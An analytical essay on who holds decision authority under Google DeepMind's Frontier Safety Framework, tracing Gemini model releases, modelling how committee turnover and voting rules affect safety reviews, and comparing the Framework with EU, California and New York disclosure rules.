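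Google could keep most of the flexibility and still let outsiders track which body holds each power. It might leave the main text as it is and add a dated page listing the current holders. Updating the page whenever a power moves would take a few minutes and would not require a new version of the Framework. Google's own staff could also consult the page, which may be important because three councils, a launch forum and a global affairs division all have some connection with the same decision.

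### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Version 2.0 had its first serious test within two months, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer sets out a model's limits and safety results. Google called the model its most capable. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said the omission broke public commitments Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit the following year. Google defended the release as experimental and said it had tested the model for safety. It published a card later in April.

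Much of the dispute was about what counts as a release. The public considers an experimental model released once anyone can try it, though the company may still be in late testing and plan to publish the documentation when the product is ready. Version 2.0 had the same ambiguity, because its rule on safety cases applied only to general availability. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been at a critical level in March 2025, Google could have argued that no one had to approve a safety case yet. Version 3.0 refers to external deployments, which would have made that argument much harder.

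According to Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model crossed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks. It had not reached a critical level, but it had come closer than its predecessors. Google therefore sped up its work on safeguards and prepared a response plan.

Version 2.0 required approval by bodies such as the three councils in this situation. Google does not appear to have published which of them approved the plan, when they did so or whether any member objected. A statement that the RSC had reviewed the model before release would not establish that it had considered this plan, because that council also reviews models for ordinary ethical and safety problems.

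Version 2.0 of the framework allowed a council to approve the response plan before or after a model's release. If the council approved this plan before the release in March, its members could have asked for stronger safeguards while the model was still inside the company. If they approved it in May, they were deciding what to do about a model that people had been using for weeks.

Outsiders had no information about whether the right people had seen the test results, but they knew more about the tests themselves. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) described Google's account of its chemical and biological tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, with numerical results and some comparisons with people and other models. It rated Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus, which covered more than ten such evaluations, as highly detailed.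 Google's account gave an outside biologist enough information to debate whether the company had chosen good tests.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and a change of definition

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends more computing time on hard problems before it answers. This time the alert threshold in question was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a mistake could kill far more people than most cyber attacks.

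Version 2.0 was still in force, so a governance body had to approve a response plan, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google again does not seem to have made public which body this was or what its members thought. The card's stated purpose is to provide essential information on a model's limitations, safeguards and safety performance, which does not include decisions or the people who make them. Google also updates its cards and prints a single "published/updated" date on each, so that date is poor evidence of when any approval was given.

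Seven weeks after the date on the model card, version 3.0 of the framework changed the critical level that staff had used to assess the model. The old level for weapons applied if a model could significantly help a "low-resourced actor", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers low to medium resourced actors and refers to additional expected harm at severe scale. A group with a decent laboratory and some money might have fallen outside the old definition but within the new one.

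Anyone who approved the Deep Think plan in the summer was therefore using a different standard from the people who assessed the next large model in the autumn. Even a council with the same members would have had to work out whether its earlier decision gave any guidance. New members would also have had to learn the old definition and the reasons for the decision before they could use it as a precedent. A written safety case would have helped, but a model that has crossed only an alert threshold doesn't need one.

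### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google began to publish more with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it released a separate report alongside the model card on how the model had fared under the Framework. Google says in the report that it followed a structured process in line with version 3.0. The report covers weapons, cyber attacks, AI research, manipulation and, in an exploratory way, misalignment. Google DeepMind promises on its frontier safety page that such reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its plans for safeguards.

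Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical level, so version 3.0 of the Framework did not require a safety case or a judgement by the governance function. The report could therefore meet the Framework's standard without naming an approver. The Launch Review forum probably did approve the release, but that approval was a different part of Google's process from the assessment that the Framework report describes.

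Gemini 3.1 Pro followed early in 2026, still under version 3.0 of the Framework. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' published terms, summarises the model's card in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. According to that summary, the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks but had not reached the critical level, and Google's safeguards remained active.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same kind of finding a year earlier. The rules required a response plan in both cases. In 2025 a governance body had to approve the plan, and the RSC was one of the bodies that version 2.0 suggested. In 2026 the Framework did not require anyone to approve it. The same people may have reviewed both plans in the same way. If so, the change of wording did not affect the review, but it removed the one published rule that a critic could have used to ask whether the review had taken place.

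The comparison also shows how rarely the strictest part of the Framework applies. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Gemini 3 models were below the critical levels, so none needed a safety case. The rule that most resembles a veto is that a governance function must accept the safety case. These releases provide no evidence of how that rule works or whether the governance function is strong or weak.

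Version 3.1 may change this, because its tracked levels are lower and more models are likely to reach them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) indicates that the company still uses the tracked levels in its reports. The Framework's section on disclosure, however, has changed little since version 2.0. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. It may tell them about the model, the test results and the planned safeguards, but the Framework's list does not include the name of whoever accepted the risk.

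## What happens to a committee's review when members leave

The current Framework does not name the body that accepts a model's remaining risk, so people outside Google cannot tell what happens to it when members leave. Public regulators, which have dealt with departures for much longer, mostly rely on a quorum, overlapping terms, written precedents, permanent staff and seats held by whoever fills a given post. Google DeepMind's councils seem to have some of these safeguards, but how much they help depends largely on how many people leave at once.

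### How a committee carries its work across a departure

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a committee's decision counts. It prevents two remaining members from deciding for a committee of nine, but it also halts the work when too many members have left. The US Federal Election Commission can take many of its regulatory and enforcement actions only if at least four commissioners agree. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has had too few members four times: for six months in 2008, for about nine months across 2019 and 2020, for about six months later in 2020, and again from early 2025. These gaps occurred even though commissioners may stay on after their six-year terms expire.

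Such a halt keeps a model inside the company only if the release needs the committee's approval. It also matters whether the company requires a majority of all nine seats, which is always five votes, or a majority of the members in office, which shrinks as people leave. Under the second rule, two members can decide once only three are left.

Google DeepMind has not published a quorum for any of its councils. Version 3.1 of the Framework does not state how many people must take part when the governance function judges the residual risk.

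Overlapping membership means that only some seats change hands at a time, so newcomers always join people who took part in earlier decisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, has five commissioners with five-year terms, and one term expires every 5 June, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why President Obama Likely Will Nominate a Republican for Two Terms* explains. These dates don't depend on when the Senate confirms someone, so a commissioner who arrives late serves only the rest of the term, and the expiry dates stay a year apart. Congress began creating bodies with fixed and staggered terms in the 1880s, and the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* lists stability from one administration to the next among the reasons.

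Senior leaders take turns on the RSC, but there is no public evidence that their terms, or those on the other councils, overlap.

A written precedent is a record of an earlier decision that later members can apply to a new case. In a review of research on organisational learning, Levitt and March (1988) described organisations as turning the lessons of their history into routines, which can outlast the people who learned them. A safety council's record has to include the reasons for each decision. Suppose a council approved a model with strong cyber abilities because only a few verified security firms would use it. If the file contains only the word "approved", a later council may take the case as a precedent for a public release.

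In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) still listed reviewing Ethics and Safety Assessments among the tasks of its Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Models at a critical capability level also need a safety case.

But staff write most of these documents before the council decides, so the documents record the case the council heard and may contain nothing about why members agreed or what they doubted. Google DeepMind has also published no rule requiring a council to explain why it departs from an earlier decision.

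Permanent staff keep the files, know which questions came up last time and can brief new members before their first meeting. At Google DeepMind, the Responsible Development and Innovation group has done some of this work for both of the laboratory's councils. Staff can also leave, or a whole team can move at once, as the responsibility team did in September 2026.

When a committee seat is attached to a post, whoever takes over the post also gets the seat, so nobody has to search for a new member. But the successor may know little about safety, since a company chooses a chief operating officer, for example, mainly to run its operations. If a reorganisation abolishes the post, the committee may lose the seat too.

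Google DeepMind's website lists the RSC's two co-chairs, Ibrahim and King, with their job titles, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the seats come with the jobs or are held personally. Legg's position is even less clear, because he is a co-founder as well as Chief AGI Scientist, and the company might not fill that post again. The clearest published rule is for the Trust & Compliance Council, which must include several senior vice presidents who report directly to the chief executive. Whoever takes over a departing member's job would usually qualify under that rule, but would not get the seat automatically.

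### An illustrative calculation

Google DeepMind has not published the size, quorum or turnover of its councils, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose one company has a single safety officer, who has a 0.2 probability of leaving in any year. Another has a committee of nine with a quorum of five. Each member has the same probability of leaving, independently of the others, and the company does not fill empty seats until the year ends.

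The committee loses its quorum if at least five members leave. There are 126 ways to choose five of the nine members, so the probability that exactly five leave is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.65%. Six departures add about 0.28%, and seven or more add about 0.03%. The total is about 2.0%, a tenth of the officer's 20%.

This advantage depends heavily on the quorum. If the same committee needed seven members for a quorum, it would be unable to act in about 26% of years, which is worse than having one officer. A committee of three with a quorum of two would be unable to act in about 10% of years. A strict quorum protects against hasty decisions by a few people, but it more often leaves the committee unable to act.

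The assumption that members leave independently is probably the least realistic one. Members of a corporate council all work for the same employer, and a merger, a reorganisation or a new chief executive could remove several of them in a week. Statisticians call this a common shock. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a shock that removes everybody, including the officer in the other company. The probability that the officer leaves is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, and the corresponding probability for the committee is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0196, or about 11.8%.

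| Yearly risk | Sole officer leaves | Committee of nine loses its quorum of five | Officer's risk divided by committee's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent departures only | 20% | 2.0% | About 10 |
| With a 10% chance of a shock that removes everyone | 28% | 11.8% | About 2.4 |
| With a 10% chance of a milder shock, in which each person leaves with probability 0.5 | 23% | 6.8% | About 3.4 |

About 85% of the committee's risk in the second row comes from the shock. Adding members would reduce only the rest, and even a committee of a hundred could not bring the total below 10%. To reduce the risk further, the company would have to appoint some members whom the same decision could not remove, such as outside experts with fixed terms. Outsiders without that protection would not help much, because Google could remove them too, as it did in 2019 when it ended its external council after nine days.

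The comparison may be slightly unfair to the officer. A company can fill a single empty post quickly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced people in such posts. A committee that has lost five members needs several new ones before it can meet again.

### When a whole committee goes at once

There have been several recent cases of common shock at American regulators. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears disputes between federal employees and their agencies, lost its quorum in March 2025. Bednar and Phillips, in *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal*, explain that one member retired when his term expired, although he could legally have stayed another year. President Trump removed a second member despite legal limits on his power to do so. Without a quorum, the board could not hear appeals from thousands of federal employees whom the same administration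 had removed.

The shock therefore emptied the board just when it had more to do. The same could happen at an AI company if managers reorganise safety staff to release models faster, since reviewers would lose colleagues just as they had more models to review. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats a lost quorum as equally harmful in every year.

The Election Assistance Commission, which oversees voting-system guidelines, stopped functioning when three of its four commissioners left on the same day. According to Legis1, the administration had removed them or allowed them to resign. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group highly critical of the removals, counted at least eight independent agencies without a quorum, largely because the president had dismissed their members. Staggered terms guard against several terms ending together, but they are of little use when someone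 can dismiss members early.

Legal protection from dismissal did not keep these officials in office either, at least while their cases were in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Grants Emergency Motion on President’s Removal Power* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Supreme Court suspended lower-court orders that had reinstated protected members of two labour agencies. Members of Google DeepMind's councils have no known protection of this kind.

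A company can refill its seats much faster than a government, however. The National Labor Relations Board regained its quorum only when the Senate confirmed new members on 18 December 2025. Most of its top positions had been vacant since January, according to the law firm Littler's *NLRB Regains a Quorum, but Few Quick Changes Expected*. Google doesn't need Senate confirmation and could probably name new council members in an afternoon. A council there is thus unlikely to stay empty for long. The more likely problem is that its new members will know little about what their predecessors decided.

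### How much the members remember

Suppose the company in the example refills every seat immediately, so the committee never loses its quorum. Each member still has a 0.8 probability of staying through any given year. Three years after a decision, on average 0.8³, or about 51%, of the members who made it are still on the committee, which is between four and five people out of nine. There is a 47% chance that they are now a minority.

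The sole officer also has a 51% chance of still being there after three years, so on average a committee and an office keep the same share of their original members. The committee's advantage is that it seldom loses all of them. Without shocks, the chance that none of the nine remains after three years is less than 0.2%, while the chance that the officer has left is 49%. One remaining member may be enough to tell the others that a similar model came up before and where to find the file.

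Common shocks weaken this advantage as well. With a 10% yearly chance of losing everyone, the expected share of original members after three years falls to about 37%, and the chance that none remains rises to about 27%. A committee with no original members left depends on its written records and its staff, unless the same shock has moved the staff too.

These figures probably overstate what the committee knows, because the people who stay also forget. Brachet and David tried to separate the two kinds of loss in data on ambulance companies. They found that companies lost know-how both when workers' skills decayed and when workers left, and that departures had about twice the effect. A safety council meets far less often than an ambulance crew goes out, so its members may forget more between cases. But unlike a paramedic at an accident, they can reread an assessment before a meeting.

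### What research on turnover has found

Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, compared simulated teams and hierarchies that had to solve a long series of similar but not identical problems. Each problem was too complex for any one person to have all the information or skill needed to understand it. The decision-makers relied on their own experience, and some left and were replaced. Teams generally learned faster and better, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, particularly when the task didn't divide into separate parts.

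A council that reviews one frontier model after another has a fairly similar task. If Carley's result carries over, a council of equals should make better judgements than a chain of managers while its membership is stable, but should lose more when many people leave. However, the result comes from a simulation that left out career concerns and the consequences of delaying a product launch.

Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) tested a related idea on real people in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*. In their experiment, 109 groups of four, recruited through a university, each built a small computer program. Each member received special information about one part of the program, and members could communicate only by instant message. In some groups, everyone could write to everyone else. In the others, three members could write only to the fourth, who passed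 information on. After the groups had practised for half an hour, the researchers replaced one member in 67 of them with a newcomer who had received the same training.

Turnover was associated with about 0.7 more errors in the fully connected groups and about 1.6 fewer in the centralised groups, in a task where the average group made about two errors. The increase in the fully connected groups is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of group is stronger. How groups treated their newcomers may explain this difference. In the message logs, members of centralised groups wrote much more to their newcomer, while members of fully connected groups tended to ignore theirs. In one fully connected group, a member told a colleague that the newcomer seemed to be working at random.

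The participants were mostly in their early twenties and worked together for about an hour, so the result is weak evidence about senior executives. The newcomers also had the same special information as the people they replaced, which would rarely be true of a new council member. Still, the result suggests that someone should have the job of passing information to newcomers, and on a safety council the permanent staff could do this.

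The same paper describes a 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which groups that replaced just one member did worse than both stable groups and groups that replaced everyone. The old members expected the newcomer to fill the role of the person who had left. A safety council could make the same mistake if it replaced a biologist with a lawyer and still assumed that someone would notice a flaw in the biological tests. Overlapping membership preserves knowledge, but the remaining members also need to find out what the newcomer can do.

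Field studies have looked more closely at written procedures. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman (2008) analyzed 48 months of turnover records from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The damage was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from standard procedures, while rising turnover did no measurable harm where managers enforced them strictly.

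Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Part of a safety review fits that description, because staff run the same kinds of capability tests on each new model. A new employee with good instructions could probably run them after a few weeks. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much less routine, especially since Google DeepMind removed some of the numerical thresholds from the Framework. When people leave, strict procedures would therefore protect the evidence that reaches the council better than the council's judgement.

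*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) studied 30 divisions of a single public agency and found that, on tasks with many prescribed rules, performance rose with turnover at first and then fell. A public agency is closer to a regulator than a shop is, and the result suggests that even a review with well-documented procedures would suffer if enough people left.

A committee can also have too little turnover, as in the first half of that curve. People who work together for years may come to think alike and stop questioning a risk they have always accepted. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* found that low levels of turnover were beneficial for this reason in a computer model of organisational learning. The University of Kansas' *Research shows too much executive turnover hurts companies* summarises research by Guthrie and Lee, which similarly found that some turnover among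 top executives could help a firm but too much damaged its performance. These executives are closer in rank to the members of Google DeepMind's councils than shop assistants or students are.

Performance in that research meant company results, which are a poor measure of a safety council. A council that lost its most stubborn members might approve models faster and raise profits for several years. None of these studies measured whether a committee kept refusing what it should refuse, so they are better evidence about how groups keep knowledge than about how they stay independent.

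### Does everything depend on the chair?

Even so, a committee may depend on its chair as much as an office depends on its holder. The chair usually sets the agenda, knows the executives whose models come up for review and decides when to end the discussion. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) argue that chairs of American regulatory commissions, together with the staff they supervise, have taken control from the other commissioners. In their data on 684 current and former members of eleven commissions, ordinary members had also become more likely to leave early in their terms. The two trends may reinforce each other, since a member with little influence has less reason to stay.

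If the objection is right, the committee loses its whole advantage in the earlier example. A committee of nine that cannot work without its chair fails when the chair leaves or when it loses its quorum. That happens in about 21% of years, slightly more than the sole officer's 20%. Two co-chairs, either of whom could run the committee alone, would lower the figure to about 5%. The 10% yearly shock raises the risk to about 29% with one chair and 15% with two.

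The experiment with four-person groups gives some support to the other side. Centralised groups that lost the person at the centre averaged 1.22 errors, and those that lost someone else averaged 1.23. But the researchers assigned the positions at random, and Argote and colleagues point out that central people in real organisations often have more experience or skill than the rest. Someone like Legg, who helped found the laboratory and write the Framework, would be much harder to replace than a student who had held the central position for half an hour.

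Permanent staff can make a committee less dependent on its chair, because they know the cases and can prepare the next meeting while the post is empty. This works less well if they answer only to the chair. In the commissions Feinstein and Zaring studied, the other members lost control partly because the staff worked under the chair. Google DeepMind could have a similar problem, since King led the responsibility team while co-chairing the RSC. Staff would be a better safeguard if every member could ask them for papers and read the files without going through King.

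The RSC is nevertheless the better protected of the laboratory's two councils. If either Ibrahim or King left, the other could run the meetings and explain past decisions to a new co-chair, unless the same reorganisation moved them both. The AGI Safety Council has only one publicly known leader, Legg, and Google DeepMind has not announced who would take over if he left.

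## How shared decisions affect who can be held responsible

A council can lose several members and keep applying the same standards, but still have nobody who answers for its decisions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. A company's safety committee has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

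### The problem of many hands

Sometimes outsiders can't find out who decided. Google's published rules refer to a "governance function" without identifying it, and even specialists can misidentify the bodies that Google has named. In an evidence sheet from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute numbered the councils that could approve a response plan under version 2.0 of the Framework, and mistakenly split the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) into a "Responsibility" body and a "Safety" body. The same sheet gives the correct name further down, but readers would not have found a list of members to check it against.

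The members may not know whose duty it was to object. Suppose a biologist on a council thinks the cyber tests are too limited. She assumes that the security engineer has checked them, and he assumes that the testers would have complained. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes a similar gap in badly designed organisations, where the people who knew about a defect may not have had the power to fix it, and the people with the power may not have known about it, though they usually should have. At Google DeepMind, the staff who write the briefings could easily know about a problem they cannot fix, and the senior leaders who read them could have the power to fix it without knowing about it.

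Finally, a member may know exactly what her duty was and still correctly say that her vote made no difference. Publishing the members' names would not remove this excuse, and it wouldn't help the biologist either.

### How often one vote decides

If the illustrative committee of nine decides by majority, a release needs five votes. Suppose that eight of the members each approve with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. The ninth member's vote changes the result only if exactly four of the eight approve. There are 70 ways to choose those four, so the probability is 70 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴, or about 4.6%. If she spends a week on the safety case while a colleague skims the summary, her extra work will seldom affect the committee's decision through her vote.

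The same figure explains why replacing one member rarely changes the committee's decisions. If the ninth member left and her successor was equally likely to approve a model but judged independently, the two would disagree about a given model with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Their disagreement would change the outcome only when the vote was decisive, or in about 1.5% of all cases. Even a successor who refused every model would lower the committee's approval rate only from 98.0% to 94.4%. This stability is useful to a company that wants its reviews to survive turnover, but it also gives each member a fairly good excuse for a bad decision, since one vote rarely changes the outcome.

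| Votes needed out of nine | One member's vote is decisive | Committee approves | A similar successor changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five (majority) | 4.6% | 98.0% | 1.5% |
| Seven | 29.4% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| Nine (unanimity) | 16.8% | 13.4% | 5.4% |

In this example, the last column is always 0.32 times the second, so any voting rule that gives members more influence over the outcome also makes the outcome more sensitive to who they are. Unanimity has a peculiar advantage for accountability because every member could have stopped any model the committee approves, so no member can claim that the others would have approved it anyway.

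Google has not published whether its councils vote. Real members also read the same papers and listen to one another, so their judgements aren't independent, and all nine may miss a risk that the staff leave out of the briefing. But a good question early in the meeting might change four members' minds, so the 4.6% figure applies only to a member who votes without speaking.

### Can individual members still answer for a decision?

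Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible much more often than people assume. On the usual view, someone is responsible for an outcome if what they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Members of large organisations often excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other action sufficient to produce it.

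Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to approve a model, and all nine members approve one that is dangerous. No single vote was necessary, because the other eight were enough. But if any four members had not approved it, each of the other five votes would have been necessary. Any member could be among those five, so all nine share responsibility.

Thompson treats pleas of ignorance similarly. In his view, an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it specifically, if mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. By this reasoning, ignorance is a weak excuse for a council member who approves a model the week before a big launch, when they should expect that someone may have cut corners.

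The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Suppose a committee may release a model only if the model refuses dangerous requests, monitoring catches misuse, and the weights are secure. Each of its three reviewers believes that a different condition has failed. If they vote on each condition separately, all three conditions pass two to one and the committee releases the model, even though every reviewer would have voted against the release.

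Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, find such conclusions "too quick" and attribute them mainly to the method philosophers use to reach them. In this example, at least, the three reviewers can be questioned, because they all accepted a procedure in which nobody asked them about the release as a whole, and any of them could have requested a final vote once the three answers were in.

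#### Holding the group responsible

Another reply is to hold the group itself responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* records the standard worry that this is unfair to members who did not cause the harm. Thompson points out that a government can fine or condemn an organisation without settling whether the organisation is a moral agent. He objects only to holding the group alone responsible, because then every member is equally to blame, or equally excused, regardless of what they did.

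An internal council is also hard to punish. It has no money or legal existence of its own, so Google would pay any fine and its shareholders would bear the loss. Google could dissolve the council, but its members have other full-time jobs and might not mind.

#### Recording the votes

Recorded votes and published dissents deal with the problem more directly. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which also has nine members, publishes each member's vote on interest rates, so anyone can see who was in the minority and ask them about it. If the three reviewers had kept such a record, it would have shown that each of them had a serious doubt.

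If dissents are published, however, members may write them for journalists or a plaintiff's lawyers, or keep their doubts out of the minutes. Publication could also reveal weaknesses that criminals could exploit. A company could instead keep a full record of votes and reasons and open it only to a regulator or an auditor. That outsider could then find out who made a decision, though the public still could not.

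#### Capture and dismissal

The last reply is that weaker individual responsibility is acceptable because a committee is harder to capture or dismiss than one person. In a hypothetical case, reviewers are sceptical of a particular model, and each has only a 20% chance of approving it. If a sole officer makes the decision, an executive can raise the chance of approval from 20% to 100% by replacing that officer with a compliant one. A committee of nine that decides by majority has about a 2% chance of approving the model. Replacing one member with a compliant one raises that chance to 5.6%, replacing two raises it to 15%, and replacing three raises it to 34%. The executive would have to replace five members to be certain of approval.

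This advantage is probably the best argument for committees, but it assumes that replacing five people is harder than replacing one. Google appoints its own councils and could presumably replace all the members at once. Public criticism might restrain it, but outsiders can't object to the removal of people whose names they never knew. A committee with a public list of members would therefore be better protected than an anonymous one.

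Thompson's proposal combines several of these replies. He would give particular people or groups the continuing job of monitoring how the organisation makes decisions and recommending changes. If the organisation later fails in a way they should have prevented, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many others contributed. He concedes that this means "creating more hands", though with more precisely defined duties. The overseers would have to be independent and well informed, and he admits that these requirements are in tension, because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

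### What the rules require Google to say

Legislators have recently asked AI companies to take on duties similar to Thompson's, though most are less precise. The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties apply to models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts the older Gemini 1.5 Pro among these models. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code.

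Signatories to the Code agree to define and document who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the chapter, a board committee or another suitable independent body should oversee how the company handles these risks. At least one member of senior management should support and monitor the work. Someone such as the head of internal audit should check whether the processes are adequate and report to the board. Signatories should also make clear who owns each risk and give the people with these duties enough staff, money, computing power and information.

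The Code requires a company's safety framework to describe this allocation. Google's governance paragraph in version 3.1 of the Framework closely follows the Code's general wording, stating that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated", but it identifies none of the roles. On a strict reading, it states that an allocation exists without describing it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies from a non-profit that tests AI models, has a separate section on defining responsibilities, which covers areas from oversight and ownership to support and assurance. METR warns that a company that copies the template might still not comply fully.

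California's frontier model law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices for carrying out the framework's processes, but it does not have to name a person or a committee. Google's paragraph mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, which may well be enough to comply. Version 3.1 was the first edition after the law took effect, so Google probably added the paragraph at least partly to meet this requirement.

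One provision of the California law could make even a vague paragraph useful. It forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it is carrying out its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If nobody at Google could say who accepted a model's risk, the state's attorney general might investigate whether "clearly defined" was true. The investigation would be embarrassing for Alphabet, even though a million dollars is a tiny sum for the company.

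New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have required each large developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor then made the law much more like California's. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Google could probably meet the law's governance rule with much the same paragraph.

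The newest commitment is a voluntary accord that six technology companies, including Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court could enforce the accord, but including an auditor and a board committee goes beyond what version 3.1 of the Framework mentions and what California requires. Alphabet's board already has a Risk and Compliance Committee, but its charter does not mention AI, so the directors would have to extend that charter to cover AI, give the job to another committee or create a new one.

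The auditor may be the more important addition. An auditor can't check that the right people approved a release without knowing who those people were, so Google would have to show the auditor which body acts as the governance function, even if it never tells the public.

| Rule | Force for Google | What it asks about responsibility | What version 3.1 provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary route to binding duties | Defined roles for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with a description in the framework | A general statement that responsibilities are allocated; no roles |
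| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | A published description of internal governance practices | A mention of legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | A description similar to California's | The same mention |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Internal reviews; no auditor or board committee |

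### Do regulators see a fuller version?

Google may give European regulators more information than it gives the public. The Code lets a company publish a summary of its framework while the EU's AI Office receives the complete text. The company must also send the AI Office a report on each model. Google has not announced whether the AI Office holds a longer version of the Framework, and Google DeepMind does not mention one in its published rules on informing governments.

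There is slight evidence that Google DeepMind has no separate document. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published additional frameworks to satisfy the new laws. The GovAI review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found no sign that Google DeepMind had done the same, and tentatively favors this approach on the grounds that a separate framework is unnecessary. But a confidential annex that names committees would leave no public trace, so one could still exist.

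Regulators could also learn the names from company records. Signatories to the Code of Practice must keep records of their main risk decisions, with the reasons, for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, including by demanding information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If Google keeps these records properly, an EU official could establish who accepted a Gemini model's risk, but an American shareholder or a hacked hospital could not.

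The Code also expects a company to explain how and why it has changed its framework. Google dropped the councils' names in Version 3.0, the framework's first edition after the EU's rules took effect in August 2025, and did not publicly explain why. It may have given the AI Office a proper explanation.

Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, compares several companies' frameworks and argues that such documents are useful because they make it possible to review a judgement. This is one researcher's essay on a personal website, but its idea is a good test of Google's Framework. A reader of the Framework knows to ask for the residual risk assessment and, for the most dangerous models, the safety case, but does not know whom to ask.

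### How outside assessors graded Google

The Future of Life Institute has examined this question twice in the past year. Its evidence sheet of late 2025 compared each company's framework with the EU Code. For Google's decisions and oversight, the Institute relied on version 2.0 of the framework because version 3.0, then in force, named no councils. It found that Google mentioned auditing only as one example of a safeguard, and that the framework did not mention internal channels for reporting concerns or protection from retaliation. The sheet gives no grades, but Google DeepMind received an overall grade of C in that winter's index.

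The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Google DeepMind another C in the summer, with a score of 2.01 out of 4.3. That put it behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) and ahead of Meta (1.32). Seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Google DeepMind was one of five companies that answered the Institute's questionnaire. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get the overall score.

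Google DeepMind's lowest grade apart from existential safety was a C- for "Governance & Accountability". Three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure, so the grade is weak evidence about who decides on releases. The experts judged risk ownership and oversight under "Safety Frameworks", where Google DeepMind got a C. That was also only one of four indicators, so the C is weak evidence about decision authority too.

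In its written comments, the Institute says it is "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind, and recommends clear authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It also says the company has been criticised for lacking clear decision-making authority. By contrast, it faults OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule the safety advisory group, a criticism it can make only because OpenAI has published who advises and who decides.

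The index warrants caution because the Institute campaigns on AI risk and is not a neutral observer. The Institute also admits that companies control most of the evidence and that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Google may have a clear chain of command that it prefers not to publish, in which case it would get much the same grade as a company with none. The panel is also a small case of many hands, because the Institute publishes the experts' names but keeps their individual grades confidential. Nobody can ask a particular expert why Google DeepMind got a C and not a B.

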